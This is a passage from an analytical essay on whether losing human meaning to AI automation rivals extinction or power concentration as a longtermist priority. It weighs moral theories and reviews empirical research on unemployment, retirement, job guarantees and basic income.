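Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, make a life better apart from how they feel. Perfectionists hold a similar view but treat developing and using human abilities as central. Lederman's version of Marx is an extreme example. These views can raise *d*. If the redundant biologist is just as happy as before, a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, would say that she has lost nothing, while an objective-list theorist could say that she has lost a great deal.

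How much value a loss of meaning would remove depends on how meaning combines with other goods. If goods simply add up, and meaning makes up a quarter of the value of life, then halving meaning lowers that value by 12.5%, just under the 13% threshold. But goods might multiply. In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) suggests that a future of happy, free clones might be far from ideal because it lacks diversity, however well it does in other ways. In one numerical example, six factors average 0.78, but one of them is only 0.03, so their product is 0.021. If meaning multiplies in this way, halving it halves the total value of life, and loss of meaning easily overtakes extinction in the model.

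However, multiplication implies that a kind, well-read and contented person who achieves nothing has a life worth almost nothing, which few people would accept. Most goods on the standard list would also remain available if human work were no longer needed. The biologist could still learn, have friends and enjoy music. She would lose achievement, or the kind that other people depend on, and an objective-list theorist has to explain why achievement should outweigh the other goods.

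A perfectionist can answer that abilities decay when nobody needs them, so people would gradually lose the other goods too. This is a prediction about how people would spend their time, and if it is wrong, the perfectionist has to lower *d*.

### Putting suffering first

Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing misery than to creating happiness. Negative utilitarians go furthest and hold that only suffering matters. One wrote in the March debate's *Discussion Thread* that extinction is not bad in itself, but that a future full of suffering would be very bad.

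For a negative utilitarian, extinction is bad only because of the suffering it causes. Loss of meaning is bad only if it leads to suffering such as despair, so it would not matter if people were idle but content. Loss of meaning could therefore rank above extinction, but mainly because extinction would have fallen so far in the ranking. Futures with suffering on an enormous scale would rank above both, for instance if people treated digital minds as they now treat farm animals. The rank of power concentration would depend on how cruel the people in power were likely to be.

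Milder versions come closer to ordinary opinion. As a rough personal estimate, MacAskill gives suffering four to ten times the weight of happiness. Suppose the despair caused by losing meaning would count for 3% of the future's value if suffering and happiness had equal weight. With his extra weight, it would count for 12% to 30%, compared with a threshold of about 13%. The threshold would also fall slightly, because any misery would make the future worth less, so extinction would destroy less value.

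The problem with the strict view is that it implies a painless end to everyone would be good. Another voter in the thread thought the far future would be bad on balance, and someone asked why it wouldn't then be right to make extinction more likely. The reply was that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules against lying and killing. Those rules keep the view from recommending murder, but they don't remove the implication about a painless extinction.

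### Faith and character

Religious and virtue-based views change both *q* and *d*, sometimes in opposite directions. If purpose comes from worship, or from being honest and forgiving, machines that do all the work don't threaten it, so *q* would be low. Someone who prays every morning can go on doing so however well machines write sermons. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that on conservative and religious views, further technological progress could keep unravelling traditional and spiritual ways of living. Anyone who expects this and thinks such ways of living are most of what matters will put *d* very high.

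People also need occasions to exercise virtues. Generosity means less where nobody lacks anything, and courage is hard to practise in a world without danger. Someone who thinks a good life consists in exercising these virtues might fear a safe, rich future more than a hedonist would.

Many people in these traditions wouldn't use the model at all, because they think about what they owe to God, their families or their neighbours rather than multiplying probabilities by shares of the future. MacAskill accepts that some reasonable moral views can't rank every pair of outcomes. He adds that special duties to people alive now generally favour preventing catastrophe, so avoiding extinction would probably still come first for someone who thinks in terms of duty.

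The decline of faith probably doesn't belong in this comparison either. Religious practice has weakened in many countries while most adults still had jobs, so the decline can't be due simply to people no longer being needed. Believers also disagree about which way of life to protect. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* found extinction prevention more attractive because most moral frameworks recommend it, and the voter hadn't seen any other plan for shaping the future with such wide support.

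### Surviving or flourishing

Longtermists have begun to debate whether extinction deserves the priority they gave it. MacAskill makes the best-known case for a change in *Better Futures*. He treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is how good the future would be if it does, as a percentage of the best that humanity could realistically achieve.

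MacAskill assumes an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best possible one, figures he says are close to what he believes. Removing every threat to survival would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

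The argument depends mostly on the low figure for flourishing. If flourishing were already 90%, removing the threats to survival would gain 18% and perfecting the future only 8%. So MacAskill and Moorhouse have to show that even a very pleasant future could fall far short. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to do almost anything they want as long as they don't harm others. These people could still get something important wrong, such as owning digital minds that deserve rights, or settling one solar system when they could have filled 20 billion galaxies with good lives. They conclude that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

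MacAskill claims to have shown only that flourishing is in the same range of priority, not that it should come first. In *Supplement*, which sets out the model more formally, MacAskill (2026) says that if the case fails, it probably fails on tractability. Companies and foundations can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment on their own, but deciding what rights AI systems should have, or who owns distant stars, takes laws and often treaties.

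The debate of 17 to 23 March 2025 asked people to vote on roughly this choice. The statement, according to *Existential Choices Debate Week*, was that extra work does more good by making extinction less likely than by improving futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI civilisation that had replaced humanity could count as survival. MacAskill pointed out that on this definition most work on AI safety improves surviving futures and doesn't prevent extinction. Some voters accepted that, and at least one ignored the footnote, so they weren't all answering the same question. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva doubted that the question was worth publicising, since most work on existential risk both makes extinction less likely and improves surviving futures.

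Mogensen raised a more basic difficulty. Extinction is permanent, but improvements to a society's values may fade within a few generations unless something locks them in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and keep rulers alive, and because whoever first settles a star system may be able to defend it. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he admitted he hadn't thought about it much. Neither offered much evidence, and little may exist.

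In an essay that 80,000 Hours hosted as a guest post in July 2026, Bentham's Bulldog argues that we will lose more expected value to moral errors than to extinction. Nearly every past society committed atrocities that it failed to recognise, and ours keeps tens of billions of animals in conditions that we would call torture if people endured them. He thinks it would be suspicious if atrocities had ended just before our own time, and greater power makes moral errors more harmful. The essay supports MacAskill's view, but not fully independently, since Bentham's Bulldog (2026) mentions in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* that he now works for Forethought.

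### From extinction to power

Concern has shifted most toward power concentration. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, says people who once worried about events that would kill everyone now often worry about a few people taking control. She gives three developments that could justify this shift. AI systems have turned out to understand what people want fairly well, which makes alignment look more promising. Progress has been slow enough for ambitious people to plan how to use AI to gain power, but perhaps too fast for governments to stop them. The US government has also shown less interest in safety laws and less respect for the separation of powers than she would have expected at this stage.

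Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* briefly gives another, structural reason. Once AI makes human labour worthless, whoever can afford the most computing power can think better than everyone else.

Hutchinson isn't sure the shift is wise. She has a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade over centuries, and she suspects that some people changed their minds for social reasons. American politics has become more tribal, and concern about power concentration appeals to allies who find extinction far-fetched. She now gives somewhat more weight to risks other than extinction, but worries that she is partly following the crowd.

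In reply, MacAskill put the chance that some event before 2100 stops life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars at less than 1%, and the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-run value of our civilisation at more than 50%. The second figure is lower if it covers only events whose effects we could predict. In the model, lowering *p* to 1% makes power concentration about three times as bad as extinction, and a permanent loss of meaning about four times as bad. But MacAskill gets below 1% partly by not counting AI takeover as an event that stops life from spreading, and human meaning may be a very small part of what is at stake in a future where AI has taken over.

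MacAskill also reported a survey he ran at a summit on existential security in February 2026. Sixteen people ranked nine areas of work, and AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, ahead of misaligned AI. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased. Human meaning wasn't one of the nine options, so the survey doesn't show how respondents would have ranked it. He guesses that AI safety still gets ten to a hundred times as much money and staff as work on power concentration.

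### Do these arguments support work on meaning?

Meaning is part of flourishing, but it isn't necessarily urgent even if flourishing matters 36 times as much as survival. Suppose MacAskill's 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing are right and, as before, there is a 40% chance of losing a tenth of a surviving future's value. Removing that risk would raise flourishing from 10% to about 10.4%, a gain of about a third of one percent, compared with 2% for removing the threats to survival. To compete, the loss of meaning would have to destroy much more of a future's value. If it destroyed 90%, as it might if goods multiply, removing the risk would gain 4.5%, more than twice as much as securing survival.

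*Better Futures* comes closest to the worry about meaning when it imagines a world full of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss who have no real autonomy and never grow. On an objective-list theory, such a world would lose almost everything of value. But this loss happens because somebody acts on a mistaken theory of wellbeing when deciding what beings to create, whereas the biologist's problem is that nobody needs her. Careful thought about what makes a life good might help with both problems, but a scheme to help former workers find new purposes would not help prevent happiness machines.

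The people who make these arguments haven't drawn that conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog writes about animals, digital minds, power and lock-in, but doesn't mention the loss of human purpose. Forethought proposes work on autocracy, AI rights, space and collective decision-making. Its research agenda includes the question of what a good outcome for humanity looks like, which could include purpose. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, which Forethought published in 2026, lists eight projects, including evaluating the character of AI systems and founding an institute for space governance, but none about what people will do with their lives.

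This may be an oversight, but it also fits their moral views. The case for flourishing is strongest for someone who thinks value grows with the resources a civilisation uses, because almost any future would then miss most of the value it could have had. That person has little reason to worry about whether a few billion people on one planet have a purpose. Someone who would be satisfied with the common-sense utopia has more reason to worry about this, since a lack of meaning might be the worst thing left in it. But that person also thinks survival would secure most of what matters, and so has more reason to work on preventing extinction.

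MacAskill's case for neglectedness doesn't carry over easily to loss of meaning, either. He expects people to pay a great deal to avoid dying once they see the danger, but almost nothing to ensure that distant galaxies are used well. People who felt that their lives had lost their point would also want to do something about it, so they would complain, vote and spend money on remedies. The loss would stay as neglected as the galaxies only if nobody felt it, which is possible only on an objective account of meaning.

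## Whether the problem can wait, and whether work on it now would help

Someone who expects a terrible loss of meaning could still decide to do nothing about it yet. The case for waiting rests on three premises:

- This loss happens only if humanity first avoids extinction, AI takeover and similar catastrophes.
- The survivors will have time, wealth, and advice from AI systems much cleverer than anyone who studies the problem today.
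- The survivors can undo their mistakes, whereas nobody can undo extinction.

If all that is true, people who worry about AI should work on human survival now and leave the problem of meaning to those who live after transformative AI.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* starts from a world where people have developed superintelligence safely and governed it well, so readers may think the problem of meaning can wait until we get there. Hammerton expected many readers to see the subject as a low priority, but thinks Bostrom gives them an excellent answer in the opening pages. Bostrom argues that civilisation seems to be approaching a "critical juncture" where people will choose what kind of future they want, so they should think about it beforehand. He adds that extreme cases work as a "philosophical particle accelerator" that lets us study the basic parts of our values. Hammerton complains that the book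 never returns to these points or explains how its discussions contribute to them.

Imagining life under extreme conditions is an interesting way to study what people value, but it would work just as well in fifty years. There is reason to hurry if people will soon make choices about meaning that later generations can't easily reverse.

### What people could leave to later AI

The possibility that humanity won't survive is a weak reason to delay work on meaning. A 10% chance of catastrophe would lower the expected value of that work by only a tenth. People save for retirement even though they might die before they reach it. The possibility that AI might help with the problem later is a much better reason to wait.

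In 2025 Forethought examined when that reason holds. If AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until then. Likewise, a philosopher who works out today how people should live in deep redundancy may be wasting effort. According to The Independent, Bostrom suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI, or humans with enhanced intelligence, could one day tell us the meaning of life.

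It is less clear whether AI advisers could solve the biologist's problem. They could design a better retraining course or predict which workers would cope worst, but she misses having patients who need her, and no advice will bring those patients back. This is still a poor reason to start work on the problem now, because if a superintelligence couldn't find a remedy, today's researchers are unlikely to find one either.

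Forethought thinks waiting is a mistake when a problem arrives before AI can help with it, or when the chance to influence it disappears early. The chance can disappear early because first decisions set precedents, or because institutions take years to change. Countries have left the main treaty on outer space effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years. Forethought also warns that decision-makers might follow only the advice they find appealing. Governments can be slow to act even on sound advice. 80,000 Hours notes that around fifty years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement.

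### Harm before the help arrives

Workers may lose meaningful jobs well before anyone has a superintelligent adviser. Scripter quotes the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and his co-author Michael Bhaskar, who expect the medium-term effects of automation to be "hugely destabilizing for hundreds of millions", whatever happens to employment in the long run.

Some of this loss of meaning has already begun. Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI* describes Petr, a translator who considers translation his dream job. Agencies now put subtitles through AI and ask translators like him to correct the result, twice as fast and for half the price. Petr still has work, so unemployment figures wouldn't show what he has lost. O'Neill and colleagues warn that people who keep their jobs may also come to feel useless to society, and that consumption could become a substitute for purpose.

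After an ordinary recession, people can usually expect to find similar jobs again. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review (Chan, Bales et al., 2026), points out that AI may eliminate some occupations for good. It concludes that help has to come quickly, because the damage job loss does to health begins at once and can last for years.

How long these workers would wait for help depends on the speed of progress. Forethought thinks AI could well compress a century of technological progress into a decade. In that case the harm would be sudden, but capable AI advisers might follow within a few years. If progress is slower, workers will have more time to adjust but will also wait longer for a solution. Either way, anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to act now. A longtermist would give little weight to harm to one generation unless it had permanent effects.

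### Choices that might stick

A permanent loss of meaning would matter far more to a longtermist than a temporary one. A 1% chance of a loss lasting a million years amounts to 10,000 expected years of loss, a thousand times as much as one bad decade. But small probabilities are easy to make up, so the argument needs a plausible way for the loss to become permanent.

Governments might fix early on which roles people keep. Forethought describes AI systems that could enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if every party came to regret it. If such a treaty handed all teaching and medicine to machines, people could lose those roles for good. An ordinary law wouldn't have that effect, because a parliament that regretted replacing its teachers could hire people again, as long as it still had the power to do so. In most cases, then, people could lose their roles permanently only if someone first entrenched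 their own political power, which people who work on power concentration are already trying to prevent. Early work on meaning could add an easy precaution. Negotiators could put an expiry date on any rule about human roles, so that it would lapse unless later generations renewed it.

Lost skills would also make the change harder to reverse. *All Play and No Work?* (2025) argues that AI could weaken people's incentives to do research and make art, and warns of "a great deskilling of humanity". If no human had operated on a patient for sixty years, a country that wanted human surgeons again would have no human to teach them. Machines could probably train them, though, so reversing the change would be slow but not impossible.

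Changes to human desires would be harder to undo, because someone who has removed her wish for a purpose has no reason to want it back. In what Bostrom calls a "plastic utopia", technology lets people reshape their bodies and minds however they like. They might turn themselves into "pleasure blobs", passive minds with an artificial feeling of contentment. Forethought gives the example of religious believers who alter their own brains so that they will hardly ever change their minds, and then do the same to their children.

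Technology that shapes preferences is the most convincing way the loss could become permanent, but it gives only a weak reason to work on the problem now. Forethought expects the technology to come late, after AI has become very good at helping with such problems, and sees limited value in preparing now. It still wants a few people to develop expertise, because the technology could affect other problems.

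People might also stop noticing the loss without any change to their brains. Children who grow up with machines that do everything won't have known any other life. If meaning is objective, they could lack it without ever complaining, so nobody would look for a remedy. The case for waiting is weakest here because it relies on survivors recognising the problem.

People today can record how meaningful their work and lives are before transformative AI arrives, which nobody can do later. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) asks workers questions of this kind about particular tasks, including how much each one matters to their team and how it affects their wellbeing, purpose and relationships. Such a record would give later generations something to compare themselves with, though it couldn't prove that they were worse off.

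### Who already works on it

80,000 Hours doesn't include loss of human purpose among the challenges from AI that worry it most. Its list covers takeover, power concentration, dangerous technologies such as bioweapons, a new population of digital beings whose welfare may matter, and the conflict that all this could cause. 80,000 Hours considers mass unemployment a serious possibility, but thinks that people who focus on it are overlooking a bigger issue. Forethought's list of challenges comes closest to this concern, with a brief remark that enormous wealth might not lead to better lives.

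Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) criticise AI safety research for its narrow focus. They want it to consider the future of work, and they recommend comprehensive support during the transition to help people find new forms of meaningful labour.

80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI. It also cites a 2025 count of 1,100, but that count includes only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. A comparable figure for loss of meaning would depend heavily on who was counted. Few philosophers write about deep redundancy, but many more economists, psychologists and civil servants work on what happens to people who lose their jobs. According to WU Vienna, a business university, an EU commissioner provided €23 million for job guarantee pilots alone.

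| Part of the problem | Can it wait? | Who works on it |
|---|---|---|
| Careers and status lost during the transition | No, because the harm comes first | Governments, economists, psychologists |
| Rules about which roles people keep | Only if later generations can change them | A few philosophers and lawmakers |
| Technology that changes desires | Mostly | A few researchers who study the long-term future |
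| How to live in deep redundancy | Yes, if AI advice turns out to be good | Bostrom and a few other philosophers |

The most urgent part of the problem already has many people working on it, and the most neglected parts can mostly wait. An advocate for more work therefore can't claim both the urgency of Petr's situation and the neglect of Bostrom's question for the same work. If 3,000 people work on the main AI risks and 300 on the part she has in mind, its neglect makes an extra person ten times as useful there, far less than the 300-fold advantage the most neglected problem could have. Rules about human roles may be the best opportunity, since governments could write them soon and few people seem to study their effect on meaning.

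### Keeping work for people

Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, argue that if governments forbade AI from replacing people in certain jobs, this wouldn't preserve what people value about their work. They describe a janitor who takes pride in supporting his family. If a machine could clean better and a basic income would support his family anyway, he knows his job exists only as a favour to him. A radiologist who takes pride in catching cancers early is in a worse position, because she knows the machine would catch more of them, and she might even feel obliged to campaign for its use.

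Cordasco and Véliz think Sherlock Holmes would lose less than the radiologist. A better detective machine might hurt his pride, but he could still enjoy solving problems and getting better at it. The policy would therefore help neither of them, since Holmes can enjoy his work without a law and a law can't restore the radiologist's purpose. People may also keep preferring human work in some fields, whatever machines can do. If readers still want novels by people, for instance, novelists would keep their role without legal protection.

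Cordasco and Véliz consider two replies. The first is that the janitor still does the work, which might be enough for him. They answer that he would feel his actions had lost their meaning, as if he were living in a simulation. The second is that the radiologist might persuade herself that the machine is less accurate than it is, or that patients would refuse to trust it. They answer that self-esteem is valuable in itself only when it rests on the truth, and that choosing a policy because it encourages false beliefs is like choosing to enter Nozick's experience machine.

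These are intuitions about imaginary workers, and real people in specially created jobs have done better than the intuitions suggest. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates a trial in the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Most participants worked for a social enterprise on projects for the municipality, in jobs the organisers had fitted to their needs. Participation was voluntary, and nobody who completed the training and received a job offer turned it down.

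Kasy and Lehner matched participants in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to start work four months before the other. Those who had started reported much more structure in their days, more recognition and a stronger sense of shared purpose than those still waiting. These gains largely persisted in later years. By then the waiting group had jobs too, so the evidence that the gains lasted comes from comparing participants with similar unemployed people in other towns, which is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups.

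The programme was also fairly cheap. The 2025 paper reports that the rise in participants' incomes fully matched a temporary 28% rise in the employment service's spending. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief by the same two economists, gives newer and less favourable figures, with a net public cost of about €220 per participant per month and an income gain of €153. To justify the cost, the other benefits, including the sense of purpose, would have to be worth at least €67 per participant per month, which seems a low price.

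So a job can give people a sense of purpose even if somebody created it for their benefit. The trial doesn't show that this would still work after transformative AI. The first group had only 62 people, in a town with a labour force of about 4,000, and they were doing useful work that no machine was about to take over. Most of their neighbours also had ordinary jobs, so a job gave them a place in a society that still depended on human work. If nearly everyone had a guaranteed job and a robot could do each one better, participants might feel more like the janitor.

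Evidence from larger programmes is also somewhat encouraging. Chan and colleagues cite research on the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on environmental projects during the Great Depression. Participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes, although neither figure measures meaning. In Arab countries, public employees report greater happiness and life satisfaction than private-sector employees, but their jobs have also tended to be secure and well paid, with light workloads.

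The Gulf states also show the danger of relying on the state for work. After oil prices fell in the 2010s, governments there struggled to move citizens into private jobs. When they cut subsidies, they often repressed people who objected. A job guarantee could protect people's sense of purpose but still leave them dependent on whoever pays for it.

### Shorter hours, slower deployment and different machines

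Keynes proposed sharing out the remaining work, and people may need less of it than he thought. Chan and colleagues report that older adults benefit from as little as one hour of volunteering a week, with only small further gains beyond two. If two hours were enough for everyone, one forty-hour job could give twenty people something useful to do. An economy that still needed 5% of today's human working hours might then have enough work for all its workers.

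That calculation is hopeful and rests on limited evidence. Older volunteers choose what they do, and many of them can look back on a full career. The biologist couldn't run a research programme in two hours a week. Trials of a four-day week don't settle the matter either, because the participants still have jobs that need them four days a week. Keynes's remedy of sharing out the work would only be possible if some useful work remained.

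Slower deployment would mainly help people who have already built their lives around their jobs. If a career lasts forty years, about 2.5% of an occupation's workers retire each year. A government that let machines replace people no faster than that could, in principle, automate the whole occupation without ending anyone's career early. Young people would know not to train for it. The biologist could have finished her twenty-five years of work and perhaps continued for another ten.

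*All Play and No Work?* treats the threat to meaning as a reason to slow AI development, though other considerations could outweigh it. Cordasco and Véliz reject a complete halt because they doubt the United States and China would agree to one and think it would require people to give up too much. They also cite a 2017 Gallup poll in which about 85% of people didn't feel engaged with their jobs. Slowing down is less drastic but raises similar problems. Forethought suggests mandatory testing before companies release new systems, but says such rules would probably need international agreement, because countries that ignored them would otherwise gain an advantage. Every year of delay could also deprive patients of better treatments.

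Slowing the transition to transformative AI could reduce several risks at once. Forethought supports this because it would give institutions more time to deal with all of them, including takeover and power concentration. People who want a slower transition to preserve meaning can therefore join those who want it for other reasons, and probably don't need a separate campaign.

Companies could also design AI to leave the most meaningful tasks to people, using surveys like the one in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* to identify those tasks. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes that firms and governments also check, after they automate, whether the reduction in labour gives people more security, time and purpose, or leaves them with unemployment and a loss of identity. It suggests starting with pilots in individual firms. Measuring these effects is a sensible way to find out what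 works, but it is still a proposal, and knowing which tasks workers love doesn't give an employer a reason to preserve them.

Petr's agencies presumably knew that translators would rather translate than correct a machine, but they changed the job because it was cheaper. An agency that left the enjoyable part to people would need customers willing to pay more, or a law that also bound its competitors. Design is most likely to help while a person working with AI still does better than AI alone, because the employer has a reason to keep them. Once the person adds nothing, a company that preserves her favourite tasks is reserving a job for her, and she may come to see that job as the janitor sees his.

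## What happens to people who live without paid work

Hundreds of millions of people already live without paid work. Some lost their jobs, some retired, some live on a partner's income, and a few won the lottery. Chan and colleagues brought together research on these groups to see how people might fare if AI did most jobs. None of them lives in such a world, but their experiences help test philosophers' guesses about how much people would lose, which range from almost nothing to most of what makes life good.

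The results depend on which outcome researchers measure, and the same person can do badly on one and well on another. Besides life satisfaction, researchers study mood from hour to hour, symptoms such as anxiety and depression, and mortality. Sense of purpose comes closest to meaning in life. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements about their aims, but few studies of unemployment include it.

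### People who lose their jobs

People in poor health may be more likely to lose their jobs, so simply comparing workers with unemployed people could exaggerate the harm of unemployment. Researchers try to avoid this by following the same people over time. The best studies look at mass layoffs and plant closures, where a worker's health or performance has little to do with whether she loses her job.

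*The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and Connolly, 2022) combined 46 samples from 29 studies that followed people in developed countries. Unemployment lowered wellbeing, especially for men and people who stayed out of work longer.

A German study, *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to the question of meaning. It recruited 1,540 people who still had jobs but were in danger of losing them. The researchers found them through the jobseeker register, which employees in Germany have to join three months before they expect to lose their jobs, or risk losing some of their benefits. Participants filled in questionnaires on a phone app every month. Six times on one day each month, they also recorded how they felt and whether what they were doing had a deeper meaning.

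The main comparison is between 95 people who became unemployed after a mass layoff or plant closure and 166 people who faced the same risk but stayed in work. The table shows the change in the first group's scores minus the change in the second group's, from the last month before unemployment to the first month after it began. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

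| Outcome | Effect of becoming unemployed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with household income | −7.8 | −13.7 to −1.9 |
| Life satisfaction | −4.7 | −8.4 to −1.1 |
| Feeling happy at the moment | −1.8 | −6.7 to 3.2 |
| Sense of purpose | −0.1 | −5.2 to 4.9 |
| Meaning of the current activity | +2.3 | −3.5 to 8.1 |

People became less satisfied with their lives almost at once, but their mood and sense of purpose barely changed. Over the next few months, most of these scores stayed fairly stable.

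This is encouraging for anyone who fears that people without jobs will find their lives meaningless, but the evidence is weak. The group had only 95 people, so Lawes and colleagues can't rule out a five-point fall in purpose. Participants already knew they might lose their jobs when they answered the first questionnaire, so their sense of purpose may have fallen somewhat before then. Only about 1% of the people invited ended up in the study. Among another 110 participants, who lost their jobs for reasons other than a mass layoff or closure, purpose fell by 3.7 points. This fall narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared when the researchers compared these participants with more similar workers.

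One month is also a short time. Lawes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Luhmann and colleagues that combined studies with longer gaps between surveys. It found that unemployment lowered life satisfaction and similar ratings by 0.43 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If one standard deviation were 20 points on a 100-point scale, the fall would be nearly nine points, almost twice the German figure.

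Mood probably holds up because two effects offset each other. Unemployed people feel worse than workers do during the same activity, but they spend more of the day on things people enjoy. In a large British study by Bryson and MacKerron, people were about eight percentage points less happy at work than when doing something else. Yet other researchers have found that people experience more meaning at work than in many other activities, even when they don't enjoy it. Someone who replaces an hour of dull but meaningful work with an hour of pleasant television could therefore feel slightly better that day but experience less meaning.

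Mental health gets worse too, though it usually improves again when people find work. In *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, which pools studies that followed people over time, symptoms fell by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations after re-employment. The reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty. What Works Wellbeing's *Unemployment, (Re)employment and Wellbeing* also reports a recovery, as well as harm to other household members from unemployment.

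Researchers disagree about whether people recover fully. According to Chan and colleagues, Tamkinat Rauf found no lasting harm in American data, but Eberl, Collischon and Wolbring applied the same methods in Germany and found harm that lasted at least five years.

The results on mortality are the most alarming. Chan and colleagues cite Browning and Heinesen, who studied Danish workers whose plants had closed. The workers' risk of dying was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later. They were also more likely to attempt suicide and to die of alcohol-related disease. Suppose 100 million people lost their jobs to AI, and 3 in every 1,000 of them would have died in a normal year. If their risk rose by the same 79%, about 240,000 more of them would die in the first year. That would be terrible and a good reason to prepare for mass job losses, but extinction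 would kill far more people.

### Retirees

Most retirees do well without paid work. Chan and colleagues report that more than 90% of retirees in large American surveys are satisfied with their lives. The psychologist Mo Wang followed people through retirement and found that wellbeing hardly changed for about 70% of them. For another 25% it dipped and then recovered, and for the remaining 5%, many of whom had left stressful or unhappy jobs, it steadily improved. Wang found no group with a lasting decline. However, the sample included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so it left out anyone who did badly and died early.

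Retirement seems to reduce people's sense of purpose, but a meta-analysis by Martin Pinquart linked it to only slightly lower scores. Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans tried to isolate the effect by using the age at which Americans become eligible for Social Security, the public pension. Eligibility encourages people to retire but shouldn't otherwise change their sense of purpose. Poorer people and those who left physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often gained purpose when they retired. This fits Chapman's view that many workers get little meaning from their jobs, and it suggests that the biologist isn't a good guide to how most people would feel.

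Retirement may also harm people's minds in ways that satisfaction surveys don't measure. Rohwedder and Willis compared countries with different retirement policies and concluded that retiring early causes a significant drop in cognitive ability. Later work in the United States and Britain confirmed this. These findings are some evidence for the perfectionist view that abilities decay when nobody needs them, although retirees are old, and younger people without work might keep their minds busier.

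Choice probably explains much of the difference between retirees and the unemployed. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they had to stop working, for instance because of poor health, a lost job or a relative who needed care. Chan and colleagues report that these people have lower wellbeing than those who chose to retire, even after researchers adjust for health, income and type of job. Some of this could be hindsight, since people who are miserable in retirement may be more inclined to say they never wanted it. But the pattern appears in several countries. The biologist didn't choose to leave her field, so forced retirees are probably a better guide to her future than those who chose to retire.

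### Spouses who depend on a partner

Choice also seems to matter for mothers who stay at home. Chan and colleagues cite Ciciolla, Curlee and Luthar, who found that mothers' wellbeing depended less on whether they had a job than on whether their situation matched their wishes. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted to work did worst, even compared with mothers who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home. Chan and colleagues rank these groups but don't give the size of the gaps, so the result doesn't help much with estimating how large a loss of meaning would be.

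Depending on somebody else's income causes its own problems. Women with their own earnings find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage, and men who rely entirely on their partners' income report more distress than men who earn about as much as their partners. After a divorce past age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men. These harms come from having little money and few options, so they have more to do with power than with meaning.

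Stay-at-home mothers are also a poor model for a world that doesn't need people, because a mother with small children is needed all day. These mothers show that a person can do well without a wage, but not whether they would still do well if a machine looked after their children better than they do.

### Lottery winners

A big lottery prize gives people income without taking away their jobs, and Chan and colleagues found that 85% to 89% of winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. In today's money, the average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones. The Americans who kept their jobs had won $5.2 million on average. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or they found their jobs rewarding. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours.

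Lottery winners who kept working are good evidence that people value something about work besides the pay, but it is easy to read too much into this. A few enormous jackpots can raise the average prize above what most winners received, and a 35-year-old with $400,000 can't safely stop working for life. Some winners may also have stayed because their friends all had jobs and weren't free on weekdays. If so, they might have been happy to stop working in a society where everyone else had stopped too.

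The evidence on how lottery winners feel is more positive. The economists Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found that winners' wellbeing improved and stayed higher. Other research on Swedish players found little difference in mortality between those who had won different amounts, even ten years later. We can't infer from either result how people would cope without work, since most winners did not give it up.

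Studying people who inherit a fortune would be more informative, because some of them have never needed a job. Chan and colleagues don't cover heirs, and they say people who save enough to retire early also deserve more study. Keynes had a low opinion of the idle rich, but it is still only an impression.

### A thousand dollars a month

The best evidence on what money alone can do comes from an American experiment described in *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). The experiment enrolled 3,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. The organisers randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month, with no conditions, for three years from November 2020. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month over the same period.

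The larger payments reduced stress by almost 0.1 standard deviations in the first year. The difference had disappeared by the second year, and in the third, recipients reported slightly more stress than the control group. Across all three years, with more weight on the later ones, Miller and colleagues could rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations, which is very small. Too few people in the study died for them to say much about mortality.

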